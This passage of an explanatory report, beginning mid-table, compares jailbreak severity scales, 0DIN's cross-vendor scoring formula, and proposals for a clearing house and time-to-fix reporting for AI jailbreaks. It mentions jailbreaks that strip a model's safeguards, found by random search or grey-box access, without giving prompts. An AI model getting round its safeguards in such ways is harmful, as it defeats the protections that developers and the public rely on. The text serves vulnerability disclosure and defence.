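| Capability gain | Scored up to 4 | Scored from 0 to 3, like the other factors |
| Structure | Four scores added together | Two scores for severity and two for likelihood, then combined |
| Effect of capability gain | A zero ends the scoring | Limits the final rating from above and below |
| Highest capability gain | Expert-level results with severe consequences if misused | About what the model could do without safeguards |
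| Hardest to discover | Takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Needs great expense, special access or special infrastructure |
| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |

Both versions use almost the same four factors under slightly different names, and both measure capability gain against a baseline that moves as other tools improve. Capability gain has more influence in the Forum's version because it also caps the overall rating, so an easily copied jailbreak that adds little to an attacker's abilities can't reach a high rating through its other scores.

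The new definition of the highest score could cause confusion. If someone removes all the safeguards from a weak model, they get everything the model can do, which fits a 3, but gain nothing over other available tools, which fits a 0. The Forum's emphasis on the baseline suggests that 0 is correct. As Tom's Hardware explains, a 0 means that ordinary policies and security ratings should deal with the problem, not that the jailbreak is harmless.

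The ease-of-discovery score can take fresh-search results into account. A jailbreak that random search finds for $58 is cheap to discover, whereas the attacks UK AISI found with grey-box access might deserve a lower discovery score even if they unlocked more.

Neither scale gives extra weight to a jailbreak that works on several companies' models. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, from a bug bounty programme for AI, does:

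$$\text{score} = 10\,(0.25V + 0.15M + 0.3R + 0.3F)$$

Here $V$ is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak defeats, $M$ is the share of models, $R$ is the share of subjects it can be adapted to, and $F$ is the quality of the responses. In 0DIN's example, a jailbreak defeats three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and produces responses of 80% quality, so it scores 6.95 out of 10.

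This formula measures how widely a weakness is shared, but not whether the responses help an attacker. A jailbreak that extracted textbook facts from every model could score 10 on this formula and CJS-0 on Anthropic's severity scale. Someone deciding which developers to warn would need the vendor count even if the severity rating were low.

### A clearing house and the missing dates

A jailbreak that affects five companies currently requires five reports, each under the terms that company sets. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a clearing house, an independent organisation that would accept reports all year and grade them by one published standard. It would tell all the affected companies and relevant government bodies at the same time, and give the companies a limited period to fix the weakness before any public disclosure. It would then credit the finder and pay a bounty from a fund the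 companies contribute to.

Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center at the Software Engineering Institute has taken reports of security flaws in ordinary software, coordinated repairs by the affected companies and published advisories afterwards. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and three other universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool that sends reports about AI systems into the Center's existing process. Using that process saves researchers from building a new institution, but the tool is at an early stage and AI companies can choose whether to respond.

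The comparison with software is limited because a software advisory can identify a safe version, while a jailbreak notice could accurately include only the share of tested variations that a certain version blocked on a certain date. The clearing house would therefore need its own replay suite and would have to rerun it as the companies released new versions.

Developers already have one way to exchange information without a clearing house. The Frontier Model Forum has arranged an agreement for its members to share data on jailbreaks and defences. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

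No developer or outside body appears to publish regular figures on how long jailbreaks take to fix. The proposed clearing house would report these times for each model, along with the number and severity of jailbreaks. For now, only isolated cases are available. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public 19 days after the government ordered its suspension, but that period included negotiations with the government, so it is a poor guide to how long an ordinary fix takes. Sangfor reports updates within a day, but only for a separate detector.

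To make time-to-fix figures comparable, companies would have to agree on what counts as a fix. Suppose a developer receives a report on Monday, blocks the exact prompt on Wednesday, blocks most rewordings three weeks later and withdraws the last vulnerable snapshot after six months. It could truthfully report a time-to-fix of two days, three weeks or half a year. A public record should give all these dates, as well as the date when someone outside the company last repeated the attack.
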